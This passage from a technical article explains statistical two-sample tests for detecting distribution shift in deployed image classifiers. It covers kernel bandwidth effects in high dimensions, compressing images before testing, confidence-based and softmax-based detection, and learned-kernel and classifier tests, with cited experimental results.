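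A better statistic would not solve this problem. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions with this covariance, no test has higher worst-case power if the direction of the shift is unknown. Power is low because the test has to detect shifts in every direction. An operator who knew which coordinate would rise could test only that coordinate and would need only about 13 images per set for 80% power, regardless of the number of other coordinates.

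The proof requires a bandwidth much larger than the median, which is itself a borderline case. In the paper's simulations, with 40 to 200 dimensions and as many images as dimensions, the median gave the same power as larger bandwidths for normal, Laplace, beta and mixed normal distributions.

*A High-dimensional Convergence Theorem for U-statistics with Applications to Kernel-based Testing* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to much more general data. It shows that when dimension is high relative to the number of images, the MMD estimate can vary more than the textbook formula predicts, and its distribution can be lopsided even when P and Q differ. A permutation test still has the intended false-alarm rate, but a power forecast from the textbook formula can be wrong.

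### When the bandwidth is wrong

In the Gaussian example, the median rule's bandwidth, γ² = 2σ²d, gives the largest possible MMD². Larger bandwidths reduce MMD² and its random variation by the same factor, and Ramdas and colleagues find that power does not change.

Bandwidths that are too small are more dangerous. If γ stays equal to σ while dimensions are added, the average similarity S falls exponentially, as 5^(−d/2). At CIFAR-10 size it is about 10⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, far below the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can store. Every similarity between different images then rounds to zero, every shuffle gives the same statistic, and the test can never reject. S decays exponentially in a power of d whenever the bandwidth grows more slowly than √d. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) notes that such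 bandwidths also gave poor power in simulations by Reddi and colleagues.

The median rule can produce a bandwidth that is too small, as it did for the Laplace distributions that Reddi and colleagues simulated. With their Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/γ), and the median rule, MMD² falls exponentially in √d, whereas with a bandwidth proportional to d it falls only like 1/d. The cause seems to be that the kernel and the median rule use different distances. The kernel in their proof adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and this sum grows in proportion to d. But they take the median of the straight-line distances, which grow only like √d. Taking the median of the distances that the kernel uses would give a bandwidth of the right order.

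The best bandwidth also depends on what changes. With the median bandwidth, MMD² falls like 1/d² when one coordinate's variance changes, which is faster than when its mean shifts. In *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025), one kernel test with the median bandwidth and 100 observations in each set had 10.1% power against a change of scale in 1,000 dimensions. A much larger bandwidth raised the power to 96.6%.

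A smaller bandwidth is sometimes better. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) applied a weak rotation to image features from Inception, a standard image network. A test with the median bandwidth detected the rotation in 3 of 20 draws. The best single bandwidth, at 0.05 times the median squared distance, detected it in 26 of 50 draws.

### Which differences remain visible

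With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but this guarantee has little practical value in high dimensions. Nearly all squared distances between samples lie close to their average, and over such a narrow range the kernel is almost a linear function of squared distance. With an exactly linear function, MMD would depend only on the difference between the means. Other differences between the distributions therefore change MMD only slightly, and random variation easily hides these changes.

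Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, prove a related result for the energy distance, which compares average distances where MMD compares average similarities. In high dimensions, the energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) cites a similar result by Zhu and Shao (2021) that also covers common kernel tests. These tests can respond mainly to the mean and variance of each coordinate.

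This weakens MMD's advantage over separate tests on each pixel. When the two pixels stop being bright together, every mean and variance stays the same. If the picture has thousands of other pixels, the change also has only a tiny effect on MMD.

Other statistics keep more of this information. *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026) simulates distributions that have the same centre and covariance matrix but differ in shape in every coordinate. The power of its new distance-based tests rose steadily with dimension. This is consistent with Reddi and colleagues, because when every coordinate differs, adding coordinates can add evidence, as in the (1, 1, …, 1) example.

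### From normal distributions to photographs

The results so far are calculations and theorems about idealised data. It is doubtful that they apply to photographs, because real shifts often change many pixels at once and the pixels of a photograph are far from independent.

Suppose the new checkout camera brightens every pixel value by a tenth of its standard deviation. This is not a fair change, because ‖Δ‖² grows in proportion to the number of pixels. If the pixels were independent, the power formula would give only about 13 CIFAR-10-sized images per set for 80% power, and fewer for larger images, so more dimensions would help.

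But neighbouring pixels are usually bright or dark together, so they repeat much of the same information. As an extreme model, suppose that all the variation between photographs comes from thirty independent patterns of equal strength, and that the brightening is a mixture of these patterns. Because the kernel depends only on distances, the test behaves as if each image had thirty coordinates, and it needs about 150 images per set at any resolution. Correlation makes the test much weaker than the pixel count suggests.

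The general formula of Ramdas and colleagues covers correlated coordinates by replacing σ⁴d with the trace of the squared covariance matrix. However, their proof assumes that no small set of patterns dominates the variation, and in photographs overall brightness and a few broad patterns may well do so. The table above is therefore best read as the case of a small change confined to one direction among many, not as a forecast of how well a test would detect a new camera. In the raw-pixel tests by Rabanser and colleagues, MMD detected 14% of shifts from ten images, which is poor but better than the 5.7% in the table, and so consistent with this reading.

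### Limits for every test

The √d growth applies to shifts in the mean, a simple kind of change. The limits are much harsher if the distributions may differ in any way. *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama, 2016) illustrates this with data spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube. An inner cube with sides half as long takes up 2⁻ᵈ of the volume. With 32 dimensions and 1,000 images, the chance that even one image falls inside the inner cube is about one in four million, so no test can reliably tell P and Q apart if they differ only there.

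Their theorem makes this precise for distributions with smooth densities. Let s be the degree of smoothness, n the size of the smaller set and ε the distance between the two densities (the square root of the integral of their squared difference). If

ε ≤ c · n^(−2s/(4s + d))

for a constant c that depends on s, d and the exact smoothness condition, then every test has worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a miss that add up to at least one half. The dimension is in the exponent. With s = 2, detecting a difference half as large takes 2^(2 + d/4) times as many images. For 20 dimensions this factor is 128, and for 3,072 it has 232 digits.

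Newer theory has not removed this limit. *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a lower bound with the same exponent for tests designed without knowing the smoothness. The bound is slightly worse than it would be if the smoothness were known.

### Images near a lower-dimensional surface

These limits assume that the data can fill the whole space. Photographs occupy only a small part of it, since almost every random arrangement of pixel values looks like noise. Researchers commonly assume that real images lie on or near a curved surface, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The manifold's number of dimensions is called the *intrinsic dimension*. For example, all pictures of one handwritten 8 at different angles form a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is one at any resolution.

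*Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) responds to the argument that power falls as the number of dimensions grows. It proves that if both distributions have smooth densities on the same surface, the number of images a kernel test needs depends on the surface's intrinsic dimension, not the number of pixels. The result also holds for images with independent noise, provided the noise in each pixel is not much larger than the kernel's bandwidth divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

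An experiment tested the theory on two sets of images of a handwritten 8, rotated by between 0 and 90 degrees. The sets differed only in how often each angle occurred. As the images grew from 100 to 1,600 pixels, power did not fall, and it levelled off above about 500 pixels. The best bandwidth was about 20 grey levels per pixel, compared with about 70 for the median rule.

A second experiment compared two sets of about 6,000 MNIST digits, one of which contained about 150 extra images from a cluster of similar ones. A bandwidth of about a quarter of the median gave a clearer rejection. The experiment used only one pair of sets, so it does not estimate power.

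The advice to use small bandwidths is consistent with the exponential decay described earlier because the two apply to different kinds of data. Points that fill thousands of dimensions have no close neighbours, so a small bandwidth leaves nothing to compare. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, however, a large enough sample contains many close neighbours, and a small bandwidth can reveal a local change in their density.

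Low intrinsic dimension only partly solves the problem. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that, for two distributions on the same surface, the intrinsic dimension replaces d in their exponent. If the surface of fruit photographs has 20 dimensions, detecting a difference half as large still takes 128 times as many images. Other methods have the same dependence on intrinsic dimension. *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022) finds it for tests that use neural networks, and *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) reports that a test based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, also adapts to the lower dimension.

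The condition that both distributions lie on the same surface also excludes some of the changes that are most important for a monitor to detect. A week of bananas roughly satisfies the condition, because it only changes the proportions of the same kinds of picture. A new camera that tints every picture moves them all to a different surface, and pictures of quinces probably lie partly on a surface of their own. Arias-Castro and colleagues leave the case of different surfaces open and suspect that it needs specialised tests.

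If the reference images and the new images lie on separate surfaces, a single image off the reference surface might in principle reveal the change. MMD with the median bandwidth makes little use of this separation because it measures the shift relative to the typical distance between images. In the Gaussian model, a tint that moves every image by 5% of the median distance produces an MMD² of only about 0.002.

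## Compressing images before testing them

The usual remedy for this loss of power is to reduce each image to a few numbers and run the two-sample test on those. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, reduced the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 32 or fewer. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the operator chooses the calculation without using the images under test. If the batch and the reference set come from the same distribution, numbers computed in the same way from both will also share a distribution.

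Compression can raise or lower a test's power, depending on how much of the shift it keeps. In the previous section's normal-distribution model, detecting a shift of one standard deviation in one direction with 80% power took about 400 images per set in 3,072 dimensions and about 50 in 32 dimensions. Compressing to 32 numbers that include the shifted direction therefore cuts the requirement to an eighth. If the compression discards that direction, no shift remains to detect, and power stays at 5% however many images arrive. Thirty-two random directions would keep, on average, about 1% of the squared shift, and the same formula then gives about 4,600 images per set, far more than without compression.

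### Projections and autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In CIFAR-10, the first 32 directions account for about 80% of the variance. They probably preserve a change in overall brightness or tint, because ordinary photographs also differ in these ways. But sensor noise spreads evenly over all 3,072 directions, so keeping only the first 32 discards about 99% of it. The remaining 1% is hard to detect because it lies in the directions where ordinary images already differ most.

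A sparse random projection needs no training. Each output number is a weighted sum of pixel values, with the weights chosen at random so that most are zero and the rest are plus or minus the same constant. For a CIFAR-10 image, about 55 of the 3,072 values enter each sum. The method is fast and isn't tailored to any particular kind of shift, but for the latter reason it usually preserves only a small part of any shift.

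An autoencoder has an encoder network that turns an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from that list. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. The list therefore tends to describe whatever affects many pixels, much as PCA does, although an encoder can also capture nonlinear patterns in the data.

Rabanser and colleagues also tried an untrained autoencoder, whose encoder has random weights. Its convolutional layers apply small filters across the image, and even random filters respond to edges and speckle. If the encoder's units set negative values to zero, noise can also raise the encoder's average output even when it cancels out in a plain sum of pixels.

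### The classifier's own outputs

A deployed classifier already compresses every image into its softmax outputs, of which there are twenty in the fruit example. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed testing these outputs instead of the images. They call the method black-box shift detection because it requires no access to the network's internals.

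Their theory covers label shift. If the pictures of each class look the same as before, the classifier also makes the same mistakes on each class as before. Let y be the true class and ŷ the predicted one, with p for probabilities in the reference distribution and q for those in the batch distribution. Then

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) · q(y)

Suppose a shop sells only bananas and lemons, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of the bananas but mislabels 20% of the lemons as bananas. If the two sell equally, it labels 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% of the pictures "banana". When bananas rise to 80% of sales, this becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. A test on the predicted labels can detect the difference, and solving the equation for q(y) gives the new share of bananas without needing correct labels for the new pictures.

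A perfect classifier would have shown a rise of 30 percentage points instead of 21. The number of images needed to detect a rise is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the imperfect classifier needs about twice as many. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the distribution of predicted labels changes if and only if the class proportions change. The proof requires that every class in the batch also occurs in the training data and that the confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true classes, is invertible. A classifier that labelled 60% of each fruit "banana" would violate the second condition, because its predicted labels would have the same distribution whatever the mix of fruit.

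The method was tested on MNIST by removing some of the fives from one of the two sets. With half of the fives gone, a KS test on the outputs of a small network had more power than a kernel test on the images. Its power nearly matched that of a test that used the true labels, which a real monitor would not have. Training the network longer increased the KS test's power further.

The theorem does not provide this guarantee for a new camera or a new fruit. If two sets of images have the same distribution, so do their outputs, but images with different distributions can also produce outputs with the same distribution. Softmax outputs are still worth trying because a change that disturbs the features separating the classes will often change the outputs too. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens often enough.

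### Detection rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rabanser and colleagues compared all these compressions under ten simulated shifts. Three added random noise at different strengths, and three rotated, moved and enlarged the images by different amounts. One was adversarial, making small pixel changes calculated to cause the classifier to err. Another removed images of one class, and the last two combined geometric changes with changes in the mix of classes.

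The shifts affected a tenth, half or all of the images they targeted, and the experiment used five random splits of each dataset. Each overall detection rate therefore averages about 300 runs, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little. PCA, random projections and autoencoders produced 32 numbers per image, and the classifier produced ten. The tests used a 5% significance level. Batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, but the MMD tests stopped at 1,000 because of the computation they required.

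| Numbers tested | KS, 10 images | KS, 50 | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 10 images | MMD, 50 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 26% | 54% | 72% | 14% | 22% | 55% |
| PCA | 11% | 30% | 54% | 63% | 15% | 33% | 55% |
| Random projection | 15% | 23% | 55% | 68% | 12% | 23% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 12% | 27% | 56% | 77% | 20% | 40% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 18% | 31% | 55% | 69% | 18% | 37% | 59% |
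| Softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% | 16% | 25% | 50% |

KS tests on softmax outputs had the highest detection rate with 50 or more images. With ten images, they missed about four in five shifts, and the trained autoencoder detected almost as many as they did.

With 1,000 images, KS tests on the other compressions did no better than KS tests on raw pixels. With 10,000, PCA, random projections and the trained autoencoder all did worse than raw pixels, because there was enough data to detect many of the shifts in the pixels themselves, including some that compression had removed. Reducing the softmax outputs to the predicted label alone also hurt detection, and the chi-squared test on those labels reached only 57% with 10,000 images.

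The share of altered images also mattered. With 1,000 images, the softmax tests detected 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of them.

Different compressions were good at detecting different shifts. Rabanser and colleagues give separate results for the compression that worked best with each test, which was softmax outputs for KS and the untrained autoencoder for MMD. With ten images, the autoencoder detected strong noise in 50% of runs and the softmax outputs in 17%. With 1,000 images, the softmax outputs detected adversarial changes in 83% of runs and the autoencoder in 40%, and both did poorly on the missing class. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are large and make sense. Noise alters what small random filters respond to, whereas adversarial changes barely alter the pixels but are designed to alter the classifier's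 output.

### A partial reproduction

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran three methods from this comparison: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections and MMD on raw pixels. Their detection rates differed from the original ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the method. For MMD with 1,000 images and raw-pixel KS tests with 10,000, the difference was less than one point.

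The results for random projections did not reproduce as well. With ten images, the detection rate was about 1%, 14 points lower than in the original. With 1,000 images, it was about 41% instead of 55%. Pullu and colleagues attribute the first gap to the few values that the KS statistic can take with ten images, combined with a correction for 32 tests. They cannot fully explain the second gap.

The lower rates fit the earlier calculation, in which projecting images onto random directions preserves little of a shift. When noise affected every image, the median p-value of the raw-pixel KS tests was below 5% with 50 or more images. With random projections, it was still 7% at 1,000 images.

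The reproduction therefore supports the raw-pixel results and casts doubt on the random projections. It did not include softmax outputs, PCA or autoencoders, so it does not test the finding that softmax outputs work best.

### Why separate tests kept up with MMD

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that many KS tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as a single MMD test on all the numbers together. One reason is that the number of images needed to detect a given gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Ten softmax outputs need 1.6 times as many images as a single number, and 32 components need 1.9 times as many. If one coordinate has a much larger gap than the rest, testing each coordinate separately can easily be worth the extra images.

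The simulated shifts also suited testing each number separately, because noise, rotation and enlargement change the distributions of individual numbers. A test can detect such shifts without examining how the numbers vary together. Pullu and colleagues instead used artificial data streams, not images, in which each feature kept its distribution while the relation between features and label changed. In two of five families of streams, separate KS tests detected none of the changes, whereas MMD and KS tests on random projections detected them all.

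Softmax outputs also suit the KS test because a confident classifier gives most outputs close to zero or one, where the test can detect very small shifts. Suppose the lemon output for pictures of bananas rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 after a camera change. This alters the squared distance between two softmax vectors by less than a millionth, so MMD's Gaussian kernel barely changes. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so if every new value is above every old one, the gap reaches its maximum of 1. This is probably one reason why, with 1,000 images, softmax outputs were the best choice for KS tests and the worst for MMD.

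### Testing only the top confidence

Sun and Lampert compress each image to a single number, the classifier's highest softmax output, which serves as its confidence. Their method, KS(conf), begins with a calibration phase after installation, while an expert can confirm that conditions are normal. The monitor records the confidence on many validation images to estimate F(z), the share of normal images with confidence below z. During operation, it replaces each new confidence z with F(z). If nothing has changed, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the KS statistic is their largest departure from an even spread.

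For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm threshold is 0.49 with ten images, 0.16 with 100 and 0.05 with 1,000. The test needs no Bonferroni correction because each image is reduced to one number. Systematic overconfidence in the classifier does not affect the result, because the test uses only the rank of each confidence value among the normal ones. However, the test treats the calibration curve as exact, so the validation set must be much larger than the batch. Sun and Lampert used 50,000 validation images.

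KS(conf) was tested on five networks trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With batches of 1,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected each of ten unfamiliar animals on all five networks. A test for low average confidence completely missed blue whales, bobcats, seals and sheep. KS(conf) needed between 50 and 1,000 images to reliably detect a single animal, depending on the animal and the network.

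A mixture of all ten animals was harder to detect than a single animal and could take up to 5,000 images, even though ten new animals are a bigger change than one. Pictures of one animal tend to produce a narrow range of confidence values, and the KS test detects this lack of variety even when the average looks normal.

They also simulated camera faults on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the smallest batch they tried at which the alarm went off in all 10,000 trials, again with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection in every trial is a much stricter standard than 80% power. SqueezeNet is a small network for mobile devices, ResNet50 is a standard medium-sized one, and NASNetAlarge was the most accurate of the five networks.

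| Fault | SqueezeNet | ResNet50 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (standard deviation 2 pixels) | 30 | 50 | 300 |
| Upside-down image | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Red and blue swapped | 500 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Noise (standard deviation 20 out of 255) | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% of pixels stuck at black or white | 300 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Half the normal brightness | 500 | 3,000 | more than 10,000 |
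| Mirror image | more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 |

Detecting the same fault could take ten times as many images on one network as on another, so a batch size that works for one classifier may be far too small for its replacement. NASNetAlarge's confidence changed least, so it is the hardest of the five to monitor this way. Its labels may have become less accurate even though its confidence stayed steady.

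A worse fault can be harder to detect. On NASNetAlarge, 30 images were enough to detect the fault when 60% of the pixels were stuck at black or white. With 80% stuck, it took 1,000 images, because the confidence values had moved back towards their normal distribution. When every pixel was randomly black or white, the network's average confidence was higher than on ordinary photographs, and it labelled every image "window screen".

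Testing failed to detect mirrored images with any of the networks, even in batches of 10,000. Sun and Lampert suggest that the networks had learned that most objects look much the same in a mirror, or had been trained on mirrored copies. Missing mirrored images may be harmless for a classifier that identifies fruit, but not for one that has to distinguish left-turn signs from right-turn signs.

### Shifts that compression hides

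Compression maps many different images to the same numbers, so two different distributions of images can become identical once compressed. Shifts between such distributions are easy to construct, and no test on the compressed data can detect them more often than it raises false alarms, however large the batch.

Suppose each image has two pixels, which are always equally bright in the reference set, as in (3, 3), (5, 5) and (8, 8). All the variation is in the average brightness, so PCA keeps only that. A faulty camera then adds 2 to the left pixel and subtracts 2 from the right one, which gives (5, 1), (7, 3) and (10, 6). The averages are still 3, 5 and 8, so a test on the compressed images detects no difference. But the gap between the pixels has gone from 0 to 4 in every image, so the fault is visible in the raw values of a single image.

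The component that PCA kept accounted for 100% of the variance in the reference images but captured none of the shift. PCA ranks directions by how much normal images vary along them, but a fault can move images in a direction in which normal images never vary. The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will work.

KS(conf) can miss a banana week in a similar way. Suppose a shop sells equal numbers of bananas and apples, and for each fruit the classifier gives the correct class a confidence of 0.9 on half the pictures and 0.6 on the other half. If customers start buying only bananas, the top confidence is still 0.9 half the time and 0.6 half the time, so KS(conf) cannot detect the change. But the banana output, which used to be 0.4 or less on half of all pictures, is now always at least 0.6. With a large reference set, KS tests on both softmax outputs would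 always raise the alarm on a batch of nine or more images.

Testing all the softmax outputs can miss a more dangerous change. Suppose the shop runs out of lemons and sells the same number of quinces instead, and the classifier gives the quinces the same distribution of outputs that it gave the lemons. The overall distribution of softmax outputs does not change, but every quince gets the wrong label. A test on the pixels, or on the embedding if the two fruits differ there, could still detect the replacement.

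Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct but speculate that they may be extremely unlikely unless someone creates them deliberately. An exact match like the one in the quince example is probably rare, but close matches are less rare. In Sun and Lampert's experiments, mirror images and pictures with 80% of their pixels destroyed both came close to normal, although Sun and Lampert had not designed either fault to evade the test. An adversary who can alter every image could adjust the changes until the confidence values match the normal ones.

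An operator can reduce the risk by testing two very different compressions, such as softmax outputs and an untrained autoencoder, each at a significance level of 2.5%. This keeps the pair's overall false-alarm rate to at most 5%. For KS tests on the fruit classifier's twenty softmax outputs, detecting the same gap at the stricter level takes only about 10% more images.

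## Training the test itself: classifiers and learned kernels

An operator chooses a compression before seeing the batch, so whether it keeps a particular shift is partly luck. A learned test instead uses some of the incoming images to learn how the batch differs from the reference images, and the rest to check whether that difference is real. This can raise power considerably on photographs, but it leaves fewer images for testing.

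### The classifier two-sample test

The simplest learned test trains a second classifier, separate from the one that names the fruit, to tell reference images from batch images. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on images it hasn't trained on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure. With an even split, it works like this:

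1. Label the batch images 1 and an equal number of reference images 0.
2. Split each set at random into a training half and a test half.
3. Train a binary classifier on the two training halves.
4. Count how many images in the test halves it labels correctly.
5. Compute the probability of getting at least that many right by guessing, and raise the alarm if it is at or below the significance level.

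A guess is right half the time, so the probability in the last step comes from the binomial distribution for fair coin tosses. A batch of 10 leaves 5 images for testing, and 5 reference images bring the total to 10. Guessing gets at least eight right with probability 0.055 (56/1,024) and at least nine with probability 0.011 (11/1,024), so the classifier needs nine correct answers to reach significance at the 5% level. Even a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would get at least nine right only 38% of the time, and it would have to learn to be that accurate from five images of each kind.

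Extra reference images help because the operator can use them to measure how often the trained classifier mistakes a normal image for a new one. If that rate is 10%, flagging three of the five held-out batch images is enough to signal a change, since five normal images would produce three or more flags with probability 0.009. But a network trained on only five batch images is unlikely to be that accurate unless the change is obvious.

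For larger batches, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√N − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

Here ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus one half, N is the number of test images from both sets combined, and z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. To reach 80% power, the test needs about 37 test images if the classifier is right 70% of the time, about 150 at 60% accuracy, and about 620 at 55%. With an even split, N/2 images from the batch are used for testing and another N/2 for training, so N is also the size of the batch.

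More training images make the classifier more accurate, and more test images make it easier to distinguish a given accuracy from chance. Flexible classifiers can find subtler patterns but need more training images. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, more flexible classifiers did not significantly improve the results. With a test size of 201, a network with 20 hidden units distinguished positive from negative facial expressions in 99.7% of trials. An MMD test did so in 100%, so training a classifier gave no advantage on this easily detected difference.

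The accuracy also measures the size of the shift, which a p-value does not. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) relate accuracy to the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. This distance is at least twice the amount by which a classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half, so 60% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.2. They run the test on embeddings of driving logs, not images. If the shift is moderate, they look for the kinds of driving scene responsible. A checkout operator could similarly look at the photographs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the batch.

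### Training a kernel for power

Accuracy doesn't reflect how sure the classifier is. An image barely on the "batch" side of the boundary counts as much as one far beyond it, which adds random variation to the result. A common variant instead compares the classifier's average raw scores on the two sets. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves that both versions are MMD tests with very simple kernels. For the accuracy version, the kernel is ¼ if the classifier assigns both images to the reference set and 0 otherwise, and the MMD is the distance between the accuracy and one half.

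Their own test, deep-kernel MMD, uses a richer kernel:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε)·κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y)

In this formula, φ is a neural network that turns an image into a list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. Two images get a high similarity only if both their features and their pixels are close. The ε term keeps the kernel characteristic, so the test stays consistent even if the network learns useless features.

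Training a classifier test fixes one scoring function, and the test can only evaluate that function on the test images. With a deep kernel, training fixes only the features, and MMD then uses the test images to find the smooth function of those features that best separates the two test sets.

Training adjusts the network and the bandwidths to maximise an estimate of the ratio

J = MMD² / σ

where σ/√n is approximately the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate when P and Q differ and each set has n images. This ratio governs power because the test raises the alarm when the estimate exceeds the permutation threshold. The estimate roughly follows a bell curve centred on the true MMD². The threshold shrinks faster than the curve's width, like r/n for some constant r. The probability of an alarm is therefore

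power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ) )

As n grows, the first term grows and the second vanishes, so with enough images the kernel with the highest J has the most power. Doubling J increases the first term as much as quadrupling the number of images. Multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies MMD², σ and the threshold by 100 and leaves the test unchanged, so maximising MMD² alone is not enough. With small batches, the second term still matters and the estimate of J is noisy, so the argument for maximising J is weakest for the batches that people monitoring a classifier would most like to use.

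### What the split costs

If the kernel were trained on the same images used for the test, it would fit accidental differences between the two sets, and the monitor would raise far too many false alarms. Retraining the kernel after every shuffle would restore the guarantee on the false-alarm rate, but would require hundreds of training runs for one decision. Liu and colleagues therefore train the kernel on one part of the data, fix it, and run an ordinary permutation test on the rest.

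Training the kernel leaves fewer images for the test, which reduces its power. Power depends mainly on √n · J, where n is the number of images tested, so if half the images go into training, the trained kernel needs a J about 1.4 times that of an untrained kernel that tests on all of them to match its power. Liu and colleagues calculate that the best number of training images grows roughly like N^(3/4), where N is the number available, so in theory the share used for training should fall as N grows. With 16 times as many images, only about 8 times as many should go into training.

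Their theory assumes two sets of equal size, but a monitor usually has far more reference images than batch images. Training on equal-sized subsamples works, but Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, call this wasteful and derive a training criterion that uses all the images, whatever the sizes of the two sets. In their analysis, the random variation of the estimate depends on the size of the smaller set, so a large reference set cannot make up for a small batch.

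### CIFAR-10 and its near copy

A common benchmark for learned tests compares CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a later set of photographs collected to match the CIFAR-10 test set. Classifiers are substantially less accurate on CIFAR-10.1. Its creators suspected a distribution shift, but their classifier two-sample test did not detect one.

Liu and colleagues trained six tests on 1,000 images from each collection and evaluated them on another 1,031 from each, using all of CIFAR-10.1 across the two steps. They repeated this ten times at the 5% significance level.

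| Test | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Deep-kernel MMD | 74% |
| Mean embedding (compares average Gaussian similarities to a few trained points) | 59% |
| Classifier, comparing average scores | 53% |
| Classifier, comparing accuracy with chance | 45% |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel on pixels and a trained bandwidth | 32% |
| Smooth characteristic functions (a similar comparison at trained frequencies) | 17% |

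The deep kernel was clearly the best, but it missed the shift a quarter of the time even with more than a thousand test images per set. Part of its advantage comes from being trained to maximise J rather than to classify, which raised its average power from 60% to 76% on four other datasets in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Newer results suggest that splitting the data can cancel the benefit of learning. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight tests on the two CIFAR collections, with all images enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels. The deep kernel reached 83% power, and the two classifier tests reached 40% and 43%. Two tests that combine kernels without splitting the data did better. MMDAgg, by Schrab and colleagues, which combines many bandwidths, reached 86%, and MMD-FUSE reached 94%. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), classifier tests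 trained on half the sample also had less power than combined-kernel tests on a standard synthetic problem.

Wang and colleagues' new test splits the data but still reached more than 99%. It pairs a reference image X with a batch image Y, blends the two, and trains a network to predict the difference Y − X from the blend. The network receives the proportions of the blend but not which image has the larger share. If P = Q, X and Y are interchangeable, so positive and negative differences cancel and the best prediction is zero. The test then checks on held-out pairs whether the predictions match the direction of the actual differences more closely than chance would explain.

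Most of these tests still miss smaller differences. Wang and colleagues also compared 1,000 real CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 from a modern image generator. Their test detected the difference 32% of the time, compared with 9% for the deep kernel and 7% for the accuracy-based classifier test, which is barely above the false-alarm rate. They list their method's reliance on splitting the data as a limitation.

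### Comparing the best losses

A different approach is to ask how much worse a single model does when it has to fit both sets at once. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences That Affect Decision Making*, call their measure the H-divergence. It needs a loss, which gives the cost of using a model a on an image x. Let H(P) be the lowest average loss that any one model can achieve on P. One version of the divergence is

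D(P, Q) = H( (P + Q)/2 ) − ½ · (H(P) + H(Q))

where (P + Q)/2 is an even mixture of the two distributions.

In the earlier brightness example, the reference photographs had values 1, 2 and 3 and the new ones 5, 6 and 7. Suppose these values make up the whole distributions, a "model" is a single guess at the brightness, and the loss is the squared error. The best guesses are 2 for the reference set and 6 for the batch, each with an average loss of 0.67. The best guess for the mixture is 4, with an average loss of 4.67, so D = 4.67 − 0.67 = 4. With this loss, D depends only on the two means. More generally, the H-divergence is zero whenever one model is the best choice for both distributions, so the operator has to choose models detailed enough that the shifts that matter change which one is best.

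The H-divergence includes MMD² as a special case but also allows other losses, which can suit images better. Zhao and colleagues' test, based on this divergence, detected the difference between 200 real MNIST digits and 200 from a generative network every time, whereas deep-kernel MMD did so 56% of the time. Their permutation test must find the best losses again for each shuffle.

*R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy* (2023) proposes a related measure that fits one model to the mixture of the two sets and compares its loss on each. This measure can miss a shift that the H-divergence detects, because two sets can be equally hard for a model without being alike. In the brightness example, the guess of 4 has an average loss of 4.67 on both sets, so the difference is zero. An exact tie is less likely with a more detailed model.

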